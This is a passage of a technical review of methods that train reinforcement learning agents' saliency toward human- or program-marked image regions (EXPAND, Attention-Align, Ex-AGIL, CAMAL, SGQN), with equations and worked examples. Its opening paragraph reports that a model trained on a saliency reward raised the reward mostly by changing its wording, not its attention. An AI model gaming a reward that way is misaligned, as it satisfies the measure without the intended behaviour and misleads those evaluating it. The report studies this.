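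A model can raise such a reward by moving its attention to the objects it writes about, or by writing about whatever it already attends to. To separate the two, Berger and colleagues compared the model before and after the saliency training. After training, its answers were about a third shorter and referred to larger regions of the picture. The researchers then ran both versions on the same 200 chains of reasoning, so that only attention could differ. The share of attention on the mentioned objects did not rise in the two attention heads (components of the network that weigh parts of the input) whose maps had determined the reward. Across all heads in the same layer, it rose from 0.612 to 0.621. Most of the gain in reward came from changes in what the model wrote. In *Saliency-R1* the box is fixed, so a model cannot move it by changing its text, but it can still favour wording that happens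 to draw its saliency into the box.

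## EXPAND: human feedback with marked image regions in Atari games

The first direct test of training a reinforcement learning agent on image regions marked by humans appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In earlier work on human feedback, a trainer watched an agent play and called its actions good or bad. Guan and colleagues also let the trainer draw boxes around the parts of the screen that mattered, and they compared several ways of training on those boxes. Two stayed close to methods from supervised learning, and neither worked well. Their own method, EXPAND (for Explanation Augmented Feedback), blurs everything outside the boxes and trains the network to give the same answers as before the blurring, without using a saliency map in the loss.

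A label marks an action as good or bad without giving the reason. If a driving agent fails to brake and the trainer labels that bad, the label doesn't show whether the agent should have braked for a stop sign, a pedestrian or the car in front. In an early version of the work, *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and Kambhampati (2020) argued that the trainer could supply the reason by pointing at the sign. Pointing takes no more expertise than labelling, since someone who can't name the best steering angle can still tell which things on the road matter.

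### From a label to a loss

The agent learns from reward by deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network. The network's input is the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. The program keeps the last 50,000 steps of play in memory and, after every fourth step, draws 64 of them to train the network.

After every fourth game, the trainer goes through a recording of the most recent one, labels its actions good or bad and marks boxes on the frames. The labelled frames go into a separate memory. At each training step, the program also draws 64 of these frames and updates the network a second time, with a feedback loss. A label therefore keeps affecting the network long after the agent's play has changed. This makes sense only if the label is a judgement of the action and not of the agent's progress. Guan and colleagues read it that way, taking "good" to mean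 that the action was the best one available in that state.

They express this through the advantage. Since the agent plays the action with the highest *Q*, the state value is simply that *Q*:

$$
A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q(s,a')
$$

The advantage, *A*, is zero for the action that the network currently ranks first and negative for every other action. When an action is labelled good, the loss is −*A*, the amount by which its value falls below the top value. When an action is labelled bad, its value should be at least 0.05 below the top value. If the network ranks the bad action first, its value misses this target by its lead over the runner-up plus 0.05.

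This advantage loss depends only on differences between action values. A label can change which action ranks highest, but it doesn't determine the state's value, which the agent has to learn from rewards. The labels also let the agent start learning before it has earned any reward, which a mask alone cannot do.

### Blurred copies

The boxes enter training through altered copies of the labelled frames. Let *M* be 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere, and let *G*(*x*) be a blurred version of the frame *x*. A copy is then

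$$
\tilde x = x\odot M+G(x)\odot(1-M)
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The copy is sharp inside the boxes and blurred outside them. The printed equation in the 2021 paper has the mask the other way round, so it would blur the boxes themselves, but the text and the figure make clear that the blur belongs outside.

Guan and colleagues make five blurred copies of each labelled state, using square filters 5 or 11 pixels wide with different strengths. Blurring removes small things much more thoroughly than large ones. With one of the stronger 5-pixel filters, a bright dot one pixel across keeps only about 4% of its contrast, while the middle of a wide wall looks the same. The copies therefore train the network to ignore small details outside the boxes, but have less effect on its use of large shapes. Guan and colleagues would have preferred to alter whole objects, for instance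 by moving the irrelevant passengers in a taxi game, but judged this very difficult even in a simulator.

EXPAND calls its technique context-aware data augmentation because the alteration depends on what the trainer marked. Ordinary image augmentation, such as shifting a frame by a few pixels or blurring all of it, treats every part of the image the same way.

Each copy has two uses. The program applies the trainer's label to it again, so an action that was good on the original frame should also come first on all five copies. The program also penalises any change in the action values:

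$$
L_I=\frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a}\big(Q(s,a)-Q(\tilde s_i,a)\big)^2
$$

Here *g* is the number of copies, $\tilde s_i$ is the state with the *i*-th blur, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. This invariance loss has a weight of 0.1, whereas the label terms had a weight of 1 in the early version. Guan and colleagues kept the weight low because a network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every state the same values, which would leave it unable to play.

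The loss covers the value of every action, not just the differences between those values, so it has the same weakness seen with the gauge in the two-door game. Pong, the table tennis game, has little on its screen that acts like the gauge. The displayed score hardly affects the expected return until one side is close to the 21 points that end the game.

### One frame of Pong

Suppose the ball is coming in above the agent's paddle and the agent moves up. The trainer labels the move good and boxes the ball and both paddles. The network's action values are as follows, with all five copies alike for simplicity:

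| | Up | Stay | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Each blurred copy | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The values differ between the rows, so the network's output depends on something outside the boxes, perhaps the digits of the score. On the original frame, the value of moving up is 0.10 below that of the top action, so the label loss is 0.10. On the copies, the gap is 0.20, so the average loss is 0.20. The invariance loss is (0.10² + 0² + 0.05²)/3, or about 0.0042, which its weight reduces to 0.0004. The total loss is about 0.3004.

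Nearly all of this comes from the label. Training raises the value of moving up and lowers the value of staying until moving up has the highest value in all six pictures. After that, the label terms are zero, and only the invariance loss still reduces the network's dependence on the digits.

The invariance loss matters more after a bad label. Suppose the agent had stayed where it was and the trainer had called that bad. The label loss would be 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 on the original frame and 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 on the copies, and training would lower the value of staying in both. But the action with the next-highest value is "move up" on the original frame and "move down" on the copies. The same label could therefore leave the network with opposite moves for two versions of one situation, and only the invariance loss directly penalises that disagreement.

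Because the invariance loss is a squared difference between action values, it is small when those values are small. If every number in the table were a tenth as large, the invariance loss would be a hundredth as large. An alignment loss doesn't shrink with the action values, so it can outweigh the reward signal early in training.

### Attention-Align

Attention-Align is Guan and colleagues' name for an alignment loss added to Q-learning with few other changes. The agent learns from rewards and labels as in EXPAND, but a third loss term replaces the blurred copies. This term is the mean squared error between the mask and a map of the network's attention.

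The map comes from a module that Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added to a standard game-playing network in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*. The module sits between the layers that process the image and those that compute the outputs. It produces a positive number for each location in the image and multiplies the features there by it, so a number near zero suppresses those features. The program can read the map directly from these numbers, without computing gradients with respect to the pixels. In six Atari games, agents with the module scored about as well as agents without it.

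This agent learned no usable policy in any of the five tasks. Guan and colleagues attribute the failure to deep reinforcement learning, which they describe as less stable than supervised learning, and conclude that existing ways of using saliency don't suit it.

That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Guan and colleagues took the mask term's weight of 0.1 from supervised studies, but a weight's effect depends on the sizes of the terms it balances. Ross and colleagues, for example, had mostly used 1,000 with their gradient penalty. If 0.1 was far too high for an agent with rare rewards, a lower weight might have made the method work, or it might have made the masks irrelevant.

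The map was also too coarse for some of the masks. With the layer sizes that Guan and colleagues list, the attention module has a grid of 7 by 7 numbers, and each number depends on a patch of the frame 36 pixels wide. The method applies each number to its whole patch, so it can't mark a spot as small as the ball in Pong. Nikulin and colleagues described the maps from this version of their network as very coarse.

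Such a map can make the mask term harmful. If the boxes cover 2% of the frame, a map that is zero everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.02. A single patch covers 18% of the frame, so setting it to 1 raises the error to 0.16 even if it contains all the boxes. The easiest way to reduce the loss is therefore to turn attention down everywhere, which also weakens the features the network needs to estimate *Q*. Later layers could compensate with larger weights, but they would have to learn this while everything else was changing too. This reasoning fits Pong better than the racing game Enduro, where Attention-Align also failed, because the marks in Enduro include the lanes of the road and cover much more of the screen.

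Some evidence suggests that the module is sensitive to such constraints. When Nikulin and colleagues forced the attention numbers to sum to 1, average scores fell in five of the six games, though scores varied a lot between runs. They also trained their agents with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, for up to 50 million steps, whereas Guan and colleagues used Q-learning and ran their early experiments for a few hundred thousand steps.

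A run with the attention module but no mask term would have shown whether the module itself caused the poor result, and runs at several weights would have shown whether 0.1 was too high. Without these runs, the result is evidence against only one alignment loss at one setting. Hundal and colleagues later trained agents successfully in a set of shooting games using PPO and a different alignment loss, so combining an alignment loss with reinforcement learning can work.

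### From AGIL to Ex-AGIL

The other adapted method uses the marks to change the network's input. It is based on AGIL, a method for learning from eye movements. For *AGIL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) recorded the key presses and gaze of three amateur players in eight Atari games. The game advanced only while a player was pressing a key, so the players had time to look before they acted.

Training then had two stages. First, a gaze network learned to predict where a person would look on a given frame, as a heat map. Then a policy network learned to copy the players' actions by behaviour cloning. It received each frame multiplied by the heat map, which darkens the places where a person would be unlikely to look. It received the unchanged frame as well, because players also act on things they remember and are not looking at.

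The heat map helped most in games where several things need attention at once. The share of human actions that the policy network predicted correctly rose from 46% to 62% in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, and from 55% to 71% in Ms. Pac-Man. It didn't rise in Freeway, where the plain clone already predicted 97%. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Seaquest in which one enemy is to the left of the submarine and an identical one is above it. The player's gaze shows which of them the player is about to attack, which can't be determined from the frame alone.

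Average scores also rose, from 252 to 789 in Seaquest and from 1.6 to 19.9 in Breakout. A Q-learning agent with the same number of training frames scored 100 in Seaquest and 1.5 in Breakout. The improved scores were still far below the best human scores in the recordings, which were 201,130 in Seaquest and 508 in Breakout. Fifteen minutes of recorded gaze data was enough for fairly accurate predictions in every game. *Atari-HEAD* (2019) extended the approach to 20 games.

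Ex-AGIL is Guan and colleagues' adaptation of AGIL. It uses trainers' boxes instead of gaze data, and learns from rewards and trainers' labels instead of recorded human actions. A predictor estimates for each pixel whether a trainer would include it in a box. The agent's network receives both the plain frame and the frame multiplied by this prediction.

Ex-AGIL improved on labels without boxes only in Pong. This may be partly because it trains both of its networks at the same time. In AGIL, Zhang and colleagues finished training the gaze network before they started training the policy network, so a given frame always produced the same masked image. In Ex-AGIL, the masked version of a frame keeps changing as the predictor improves, while the other network learns from it. Even in a stationary game with fixed rewards, that network's inputs therefore change during training, as well as its targets.

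Pong is also the easiest of the five tasks for the predictor, because the same three objects matter in every frame. In Asterix, the annotation program marks only the closest targets and the enemies in nearby lanes, so the predictor has to locate the agent and judge distances. Training the predictor in advance would have tested this account, but it would have required marked frames from a good player, and a beginning agent doesn't produce such frames.

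Ex-AGIL also depends on its predictor whenever the agent plays, so a wrong prediction can affect the next move. EXPAND needs the boxes only for the labelled frames in memory. After training, its agent is an ordinary Q-network that receives ordinary frames.

### How much the marks saved

Four of the five tasks are Atari games: Pong, Asterix, Enduro and the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In the fifth, Pixel-Taxi, the agent drives on a grid and earns a reward only for picking up the correct passenger and taking them to a destination. The passengers start in random places, so a memorised route doesn't help. Guan and colleagues ran each method five times with different random seeds.

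Programs replaced the human trainer in all these comparisons. In the early version, agents that had already learned Pong and Pixel-Taxi supplied the good and bad labels. A hand-written program drew boxes around objects such as the taxi, passenger and destination in Pixel-Taxi, and the player's car, the lanes and the cars ahead in Enduro. This makes the comparison fair, because every method gets equally consistent feedback. It also makes the feedback better than a person's would be, because people get tired and overlook objects.

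In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, Guan and colleagues report that EXPAND needed about 35% fewer steps of play and about 35% fewer labels than training on labels alone. These two reductions are largely the same result, because the program requests labels on one game in four. The number of labels is therefore roughly a quarter of the number of steps, and an agent that learns in fewer games uses fewer labels. The early version's figures for Pong fit this pattern. EXPAND took 170,000 steps and 40,000 labels, while the same agent without boxes took about 230,000 steps and more than 55,000 labels. Finding out how to use a fixed number of labels would require an experiment that varied the number of labels separately from the amount of play.

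In *Montezuma's Revenge*, EXPAND did no better than labels alone. Because the game rarely gives rewards, the agent may have learned almost entirely from the labels. If a trainer judges every move correctly, the agent can get through the room by following those judgments, and it has less need to know which objects they were about.

The early version included an ablation, which tests the method with parts removed. In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, repeating the label on the blurred copies and adding the invariance loss each helped on its own, and using both worked best. The invariance loss may matter, despite looking negligible in the Pong example, because it continues to apply after the network agrees with the labels, when the larger terms have dropped to zero.

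The choice of filters seems less important. Going from one copy per state to five or twelve brought only slight gains. In a control that blurred whole frames and ignored the boxes, filters drawn at random did about as well as fixed ones.

Guan and colleagues also checked whether their agents had come to depend on the marked objects. They used SARFA, a saliency score that is high when disturbing a region affects the value of one action but not the others. For the marked region $I^r$, a good action $a_g$ and a bad action $a_b$, they calculated

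$$
S_F=\frac{\text{SARFA}(I^r,a_g)}{\text{SARFA}(I^r,a_g)+\text{SARFA}(I^r,a_b)}
$$

This ratio is 0.5 when the objects matter equally to both actions and approaches 1 when they matter only to the good one. EXPAND's agents scored higher than agents trained on labels alone. Their scores also peaked early in training, which Guan and colleagues attribute to overfitting, since the memory then held only a few, similar labelled states. But the ratio can be high even when the objects have little effect on either action, so it doesn't show how much the agents used the objects compared with the rest of the screen.

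### Marks from people

Drawing several boxes on each of thousands of frames would take far too long, so Guan and colleagues built an interface that draws most of them automatically. A detection and tracking program finds objects that might matter and follows them across frames. In Enduro, it highlights all the lanes and cars, and the trainer only has to deselect the irrelevant ones. The trainer can also draw boxes by hand. The recording plays like a video at a speed the trainer chooses, and the trainer presses one key for a good action, another for a bad one and a third to give no feedback.

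Because everything starts out highlighted, a trainer in a hurry will tend to leave too many boxes rather than too few. This is useful in EXPAND because an unnecessary box only keeps part of the background sharp in the copies, which the network can still use or ignore. A missing box does more damage, because it trains the network to give the same values whether or not it can see the object clearly. A box can still be missing if the tracker fails to detect an object.

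Three graduate students tried the interface on Enduro. In 30 minutes they produced 2,026 labels with boxes, about 16% fewer than the 2,405 they produced without boxes. If the boxes also cut the number of labels needed by 35%, as in Pixel-Taxi and Pong, trainers would spend about 23% less time overall. That estimate combines real people in one game with programmed annotations in two others, so it shows only that drawing boxes could save time.

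People can give more than one label per second only because neighbouring frames are so alike. At that pace, a person would still need about ten hours to give the 40,000 labels that the programmed trainer gave in Pong. Three students who knew what the study was about are also a small sample for judging how ordinary users would mark a screen.

### Later uses of the idea

Later systems also have people mark what matters but use the marks differently. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting many kinds of human feedback, lets people draw boxes on video frames. It trains a predictor on these boxes, then either gives the agent the predicted map as an extra image channel or multiplies the image by the map. This is closer to Ex-AGIL than to EXPAND, and the agent again depends on a predictor during play.

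In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) criticises EXPAND as a custom method that works only with images. Karalus has people mark the important moments in a recording instead of regions of a frame. Many robots combine cameras with other sensors whose readings mean little to a person, but anyone who can follow the recording can point to the moment when something went wrong.

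## CAMAL: supervising attention through the value estimate in ViZDoom

CAMAL (Class Activation Map Attention Learning), which Hundal and colleagues published in May 2026, applies the same alignment loss to image classifiers and to agents in ViZDoom, a set of test environments based on the first-person shooter *Doom*. Unlike Attention-Align, it produced agents that could play. It moved their saliency onto the marked objects but did not reliably raise their scores.

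### From feature maps to a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method that CAMAL uses to compute saliency. A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, coarse grids of numbers that each record where a learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose patterns resemble objects or their parts but still have a location. For each feature map $A^k$, the program averages the derivative of the explained output *y* over the *Z* cells of the grid. This average is the map's weight, and the heat map combines all *K* weighted maps:

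$$
w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{ij}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad G=\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k w_kA^k\Big)
$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the heat map shows only places that raise the output. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, this helps keep the dog out of the map for "cat". CAMAL uses a version of the map with values between 0 and 1, called *H* below.

Selvaraju and colleagues used such maps to find a fault in a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, then fixed it by changing the training data. The classifier scored 82% on new pictures, and its heat maps highlighted faces and hair. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, the score rose to 90%. CAMAL instead keeps the data unchanged and trains on the heat map itself.

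### Saliency inside and outside the mask

CAMAL compares *H* with a mask *M*, which is 1 on the relevant objects and 0 elsewhere, by taking two averages:

$$
\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}M_{ij}},\qquad
\beta=\frac{\sum_{ij}H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}
$$

The mean saliency inside the mask is $\alpha$, and the mean outside it is $\beta$. Training adds $\lambda(\beta-\alpha)$, averaged over the batch, to the usual loss. The difference $\beta-\alpha$ is −1 when the saliency map covers exactly the mask and 1 when it covers exactly the area outside it.

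Suppose the last layer has a grid of 3 by 3 cells and two feature maps. One responds to a monster, with a value of 5 in the central cell and 3 in the cell below. The other responds to a lamp on the wall, with 6 in the top middle cell and 8 in the top right. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted values are 1.0 and 0.6 for the monster and 0.6 and 0.8 for the lamp. Dividing by *K* = 2 halves all four, and scaling the largest back to 1 restores them:

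$$
H=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.6&0.8\\0&1.0&0\\0&0.6&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Then $\alpha$ = (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 and $\beta$ = (0.6 + 0.8)/7 = 0.2, so the added loss is −0.6. A cell inside the mask counts for more than a cell outside it, because the mask is smaller than the area around it. Raising the monster's 0.6 cell to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.1, while the lamp's cell would have to drop by 0.7 to have the same effect. If a monster covers 2% of a frame, each of its pixels counts 49 times as much as a pixel elsewhere.

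This weighting avoids the weakness of Attention-Align, whose squared error could be reduced by turning attention down everywhere. The Pong calculation used a mask covering 2% of the frame and a patch covering 18%. With those sizes, highlighting the patch that contains the mask gives $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ ≈ 0.16, which lowers the added loss from 0, its value for a map of zeros, to −0.84. This may be one reason why CAMAL's agents learned and Attention-Align's did not, though the games, the learning algorithm and the amount of training also differed.

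Some earlier losses for classifiers penalise only saliency outside the mask. To compare this form with $\beta-\alpha$, Hundal and colleagues made artificial heat maps by shifting the masks of pet photographs by increasing amounts. The rank correlation between the size of the shift and the loss was 0.98 for $\beta-\alpha$ and 0.50 for the form without $\alpha$. When they shrank the masks instead, so that the heat map covered only part of the animal, the loss without $\alpha$ did not change. They want a network to use the entire object, which is a stricter requirement than that of Ross and colleagues, who left the relevant region unconstrained.

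### One backward pass for the whole batch

Grad-CAM needs the derivative of each image's own score, and a simple program would run a separate backward pass for every image in the batch. CAMAL adds up the scores and differentiates the sum once. If the network processes each image separately, the feature maps of image 1 have no effect on the score of image 2, so

$$
\frac{\partial (y_1+y_2)}{\partial A^k_1}=\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial A^k_1}+0
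$$

Each image therefore gets the same heat map as it would from its own backward pass, unless a layer between the feature maps and the score mixes information across the batch, as batch normalisation does during training.

The saving matters for agents because they train on so many frames. At Hundal and colleagues' settings, 10 million steps of play lead to about 156,000 updates on 256 frames each. A separate pass for each frame would require about 40 million passes, whereas the sum requires only one per update. The extra computation made their classifiers take between 0.2% and 73% longer to train, depending on the network and dataset. A trained network needs neither masks nor heat maps, so it runs as fast as one trained without them.

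### Explaining the critic

The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between play and training. In these experiments, the agent plays eight copies of the game for 128 steps each, then trains on those 1,024 steps four times. Reusing the same play can push the policy too far, because the recorded returns came from the old policy. PPO therefore removes the incentive to change a recorded action's probability further once that probability has moved by a set proportion, here 10%, in the direction the returns favour.

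CAMAL adds $\beta-\alpha$ to PPO's loss with a weight of 1, as it does for classifiers. The explained output is the critic's value estimate *V*(*s*) instead of the score of the correct class.

Hundal and colleagues used the value estimate because the correct action isn't known, but they could also have used the policy. Grad-CAM works with any differentiable output, including the log probability of the action that the agent took. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) had already presented separate saliency maps for the policy and the value estimate of actor-critic agents. But *V* has a practical advantage, since each frame has only one state value, whichever action the agent chooses.

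A constraint on the critic can affect the actor only through layers they share. Hundal and colleagues used the default network of CleanRL, a reinforcement learning library. In CleanRL's standard PPO network for screen images, the actor and the critic share every layer except the last. The mask term therefore shapes features the actor also uses, but it doesn't control which of them the actor relies on. The actor could still respond to the lamp even when the heat map for *V* highlights the monster.

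When the policy and value estimate share layers, making the estimate more accurate can make the policy work less well in new levels. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this trade-off in experiments with randomly generated levels, where an accurate estimate can require memorising how many steps remain in a particular level. That information doesn't help the agent choose an action. An object mask might discourage this memorising by keeping background details out of the critic, but the critic could then become less accurate.

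### Which games suit an object mask

ViZDoom can supply the masks automatically. Its *GameState* documents a buffer that labels the visible objects in each frame by category, such as "Monster". Hundal and colleagues cite ViZDoom among the benchmarks that provide masks, but don't list the categories they counted as relevant. A mask of monsters suits *V* only if the visible monsters largely determine the expected return. How much they do so varies between the four games Hundal and colleagues chose, whose rules are in ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*.

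The Basic scenario suits this method because the monster's position relative to the player accounts for most of the variation in *V*. One monster stands somewhere along the opposite wall, and the player moves sideways and shoots. The player loses 1 point for each tick of the game clock and 5 for each shot, and gains 106 for the kill. Hundal and colleagues clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so a missed shot is penalized no more than waiting, and the return depends only on how quickly the player kills the monster. At their discount factor of 0.99, a state is worth 1 if the next step kills the monster and about −8.7 if the player has to move for ten steps first.

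In Defend the Center, five monsters approach from around a circle, and the player can only turn and shoot. A kill earns 1 point and dying loses 1. Dead monsters reappear after a while, so the ammunition limits how many more the player can kill. For a player who needs ten steps and one bullet per kill, the remaining kills are worth about 3.7 with five bullets and 8.2 with twenty, even if the monsters on screen are the same. The sample settings in ViZDoom's *Configuration files* turn on the status display, which shows the ammunition. If it was also on in these experiments, a mask of monsters would have marked the ammunition count as irrelevant, like the gauge in the two-door game.

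The player can also face a wall with no monster in view. The mask is then empty and the formula for $\alpha$ divides by zero, so the program needs a special rule for this case. *V* still depends on the monsters behind the player. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a similar example from a driving game. The part of the network that estimated *V* was sensitive to the horizon, where new cars appear, and to the score. A mask of the visible cars would leave out the score and any empty part of the horizon.

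Grad-CAM discards regions that lower the explained output, which causes a different problem in Take Cover. The player can only dodge fireballs and earns a point for each tick alive, so monsters and fireballs lower *V*. Suppose the 3 by 3 example has a third feature map, with a weight of −0.2, which responds to a fireball in the left-hand cell of the middle row with a value of 5. The weighted value is −1.0, so ReLU turns it into 0. If the mask includes the fireball, $\alpha$ falls to 0.53, $\beta$ rises to 0.23 and the added loss worsens from −0.6 to −0.3, even though the fireball's weighted value is as large as that of the monster's central cell, with the opposite sign.

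This could explain one reported difference. The heat maps of the plain PPO agents in Take Cover lay on the background, which Hundal and colleagues count as a fault. But a background free of fireballs is a good sign for the player, so a sound critic might well produce such a map. The CAMAL agents' maps lay on the relevant objects instead. Grad-CAM averages each weight over the whole grid, while later layers can treat every cell differently, so a cell showing a threat may appear in the heat map even though its actual effect on *V* is negative.

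Other saliency methods would handle threats better. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a version of Grad-CAM that reverses the sign of the gradient to highlight what lowers the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* blurs the image one spot at a time and squares the change in the output, so increases and decreases of the same size count equally.

### Better overlap, uncertain returns

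The fourth game, Defend the Line, puts six monsters along the opposite wall, three of which shoot. In each game, Hundal and colleagues trained five agents with CAMAL and five with plain PPO, for 10 million steps each. To measure overlap, they kept only the parts of the heat map above 0.7, then divided the area those parts share with the mask by the total area covered by either. In the worked example, the central cell and the lamp's right-hand cell are above 0.7. One of these two cells is also in the mask, and together with the mask they cover three cells, so the overlap is 1/3.

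To compare the methods, they paired each CAMAL agent with each plain agent in the same game, for 25 pairs per game, and computed the share of pairs in which the CAMAL agent did better. They averaged this share over the four games and considered CAMAL significantly better if the average's 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 0.5. CAMAL's overlap was significantly better. Its mean return was also higher, but not significantly.

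With so few runs, the comparison could detect only a large advantage. If two methods were equally good, the average share would fall between about 0.31 and 0.69 in 95% of such experiments, by a normal approximation. The result is compatible with no benefit or a moderate one. The masks also had little to correct, because the agents played the games they had trained on, and those games had no planted shortcut that later stopped working.

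These games also do not test the method under sparse reward. Basic and Take Cover give a reward at every step, and the other two give one for every kill. In Take Cover, a state from which the player will survive another 50 steps is worth about 39 points with clipped rewards. A critic that starts near zero has a squared error above 1,000 there, while $\beta-\alpha$ stays between −1 and 1. The mask term is therefore less likely to outweigh the rewards than it would be in the fifty-square corridor.

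The same loss gave clearer benefits in classifiers. Hundal and colleagues trained six networks on images of breast ultrasound scans, 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flower. For ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the overlap between heat maps and object masks on the pet images rose from 10.8% to 67.2%, and accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.2%. Mean accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 12 points, though some of the gains were not significant. But a rival method that took its target regions from CLIP, a vision-language model, was about as accurate as CAMAL even though its overlap with the masks never exceeded 13%. The gains in accuracy may therefore have little to do with how well the heat maps match the objects.

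Hundal and colleagues tested how faithful the classifiers' heat maps were by blacking out pixels in order of saliency and measuring how quickly confidence fell. The area under the curve of confidence against pixels removed was 13.6% smaller with CAMAL than with ordinary training, so CAMAL's maps better identified the pixels that mattered. They did not run this test on agents because an agent's output may depend on future states, which makes removing pixels frame by frame less meaningful.

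That reason is only partly convincing. Future states determine whether *V* is correct, but the network computes *V* from the last four frames. Blacking out a monster in those frames would still show whether the estimate depends on it, but not whether the agent plays worse when it can't see the monster, because a change in *V* might not change the action.

Hundal and colleagues conclude from the uncertain returns that supervising attention needs to be refined further for more complex tasks, to account for the game's dynamics and reward structure. They don't propose a specific change. In Defend the Center, the masks could mark places where monsters are about to appear, to account for the dynamics, and the ammunition count, to account for the rewards.

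## SGQN and ViSaRL: keeping human masks out of the reinforcement learning loss

Attention-Align and CAMAL compare the agent's saliency with a supplied mask while the agent learns from reward. Saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN) and ViSaRL (Visual Saliency-Guided Reinforcement Learning) drop that comparison. SGQN replaces the supplied mask with one computed from the agent's own saliency. ViSaRL still uses marks made by people, but to prepare the network's input before training on rewards begins.

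### A mask made from the agent's own saliency

An agent that has learned to control a simulated robot from images often fails when the background changes. In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this by making the agent depend on fewer pixels. They built SGQN on soft actor-critic (SAC), whose critic estimates *Q*. The actor and critic share an encoder, the layers that turn an image into a list of features.

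For each training frame, the program computes how *Q* responds to every input value. It uses guided backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. It then sets the highest 5% of the results to 1 and the rest to 0 to produce the mask $M_\rho$. The input is three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers, so the mask keeps about 3,200 of them. In two tasks where the moving objects are small, it keeps 2%.

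The first addition to SAC is a consistency loss, which compares *Q* on the full image with *Q* on the masked one:

$$
L_C=\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot M_\rho,a)\big)^2\Big]
$$

The program adds this term to the critic's usual loss with a weight $\lambda$. The term resembles EXPAND's invariance loss, but it uses black pixels instead of the blur and the agent's saliency instead of the trainer's boxes. Training lowers it by making *Q* depend less on the pixels that the mask removes. Bertoin and colleagues adapted the idea from a method for classifiers. The term needs no second derivatives, because a hard threshold sets the mask and small changes to the weights almost never alter it.

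The second addition is an auxiliary task. The program blends the frame with a random photograph, an alteration written $\tau(s)$. A decoder *D* then has to recover the mask of the original frame from the encoder's features *f* for the blended one:

$$
L_{SL}=\mathbb E\Big[\text{BCE}\big(D(f(\tau(s)),a),\,M_\rho(s,a)\big)\Big]
$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, computed here for every value in the mask. The loss is low only if the encoder's features still identify the important places when a photograph covers them. Bertoin and colleagues expect the two losses to help each other. The consistency loss sharpens the saliency maps, which gives the decoder cleaner targets, and the better features then produce better maps.

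This design avoids the mismatch between masks and values in the two-door game, because a gauge that changes *Q* has a large gradient and tends to stay in the mask. The program also makes a new mask for every frame it trains on, so it still has masks when the policy reaches new states.

The mask's fixed size can still cause trouble, because some tasks may need more of the image than the mask keeps. Bertoin and colleagues chose the size by looking at masks for several settings. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, keeping 5% of the image instead of 2% lowered the score in the hardest test from 569 to 457. In Ball in cup, the same change made almost no difference.

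After training, the agent needs only the encoder and the actor. The decoder can be kept to estimate a saliency map for each action without a backward pass, but the map describes the critic rather than the actor, which chooses the action.

### New backgrounds, colours and textures

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks for 500,000 steps with a fixed background, then tested the agents, without further training, in two altered versions of each task. "Video easy" puts a video behind the scene. "Video hard" also replaces the ground and the shadows. They averaged the scores over five runs, and the maximum score is 1,000.

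| | Training background | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with the consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

The best competing methods averaged 836 on video easy and 468 on video hard. On video hard, the consistency loss alone added 236 points to SAC and mask prediction alone added 249. Together they added 621, which fits the claim that each makes the other more effective.

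Mask prediction alone scored 375 on video hard, less than the 430 scored by SODA, a rival method that doesn't use saliency. SODA trains the encoder to give similar features for a blended frame and the original. Bertoin and colleagues also combined SODA with SVEA, a method that trains *Q* on altered frames, because the pair roughly parallels SGQN's two losses. The combination averaged 401, less than either method alone, so combining any two such losses is not enough to produce SGQN's result.

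Another test changed the colours and textures of the table and background in two robot tasks. In Reach, where the arm has to move to a red disc, SGQN scored 31.8 in the training scene and averaged 24.9 in three new ones, while SVEA fell from 32.2 to −6.1. In Peg in box, SGQN had the best average, 64.4 against 38.6 for SVEA, but in one of the three scenes it scored −72.0, the lowest of the four methods.

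Nobody marked any images for these experiments, but people supplied some knowledge of what was irrelevant when they chose how to alter the images. The program blended in photographs for the video tests, but Bertoin and colleagues switched to random filters that change colour and texture for the robot tests, because these better matched the new scenes. Choosing an alteration to match the new scenes requires knowing roughly what will change, which is part of the information an annotation mask would contain.

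### When the saliency already rests on a shortcut

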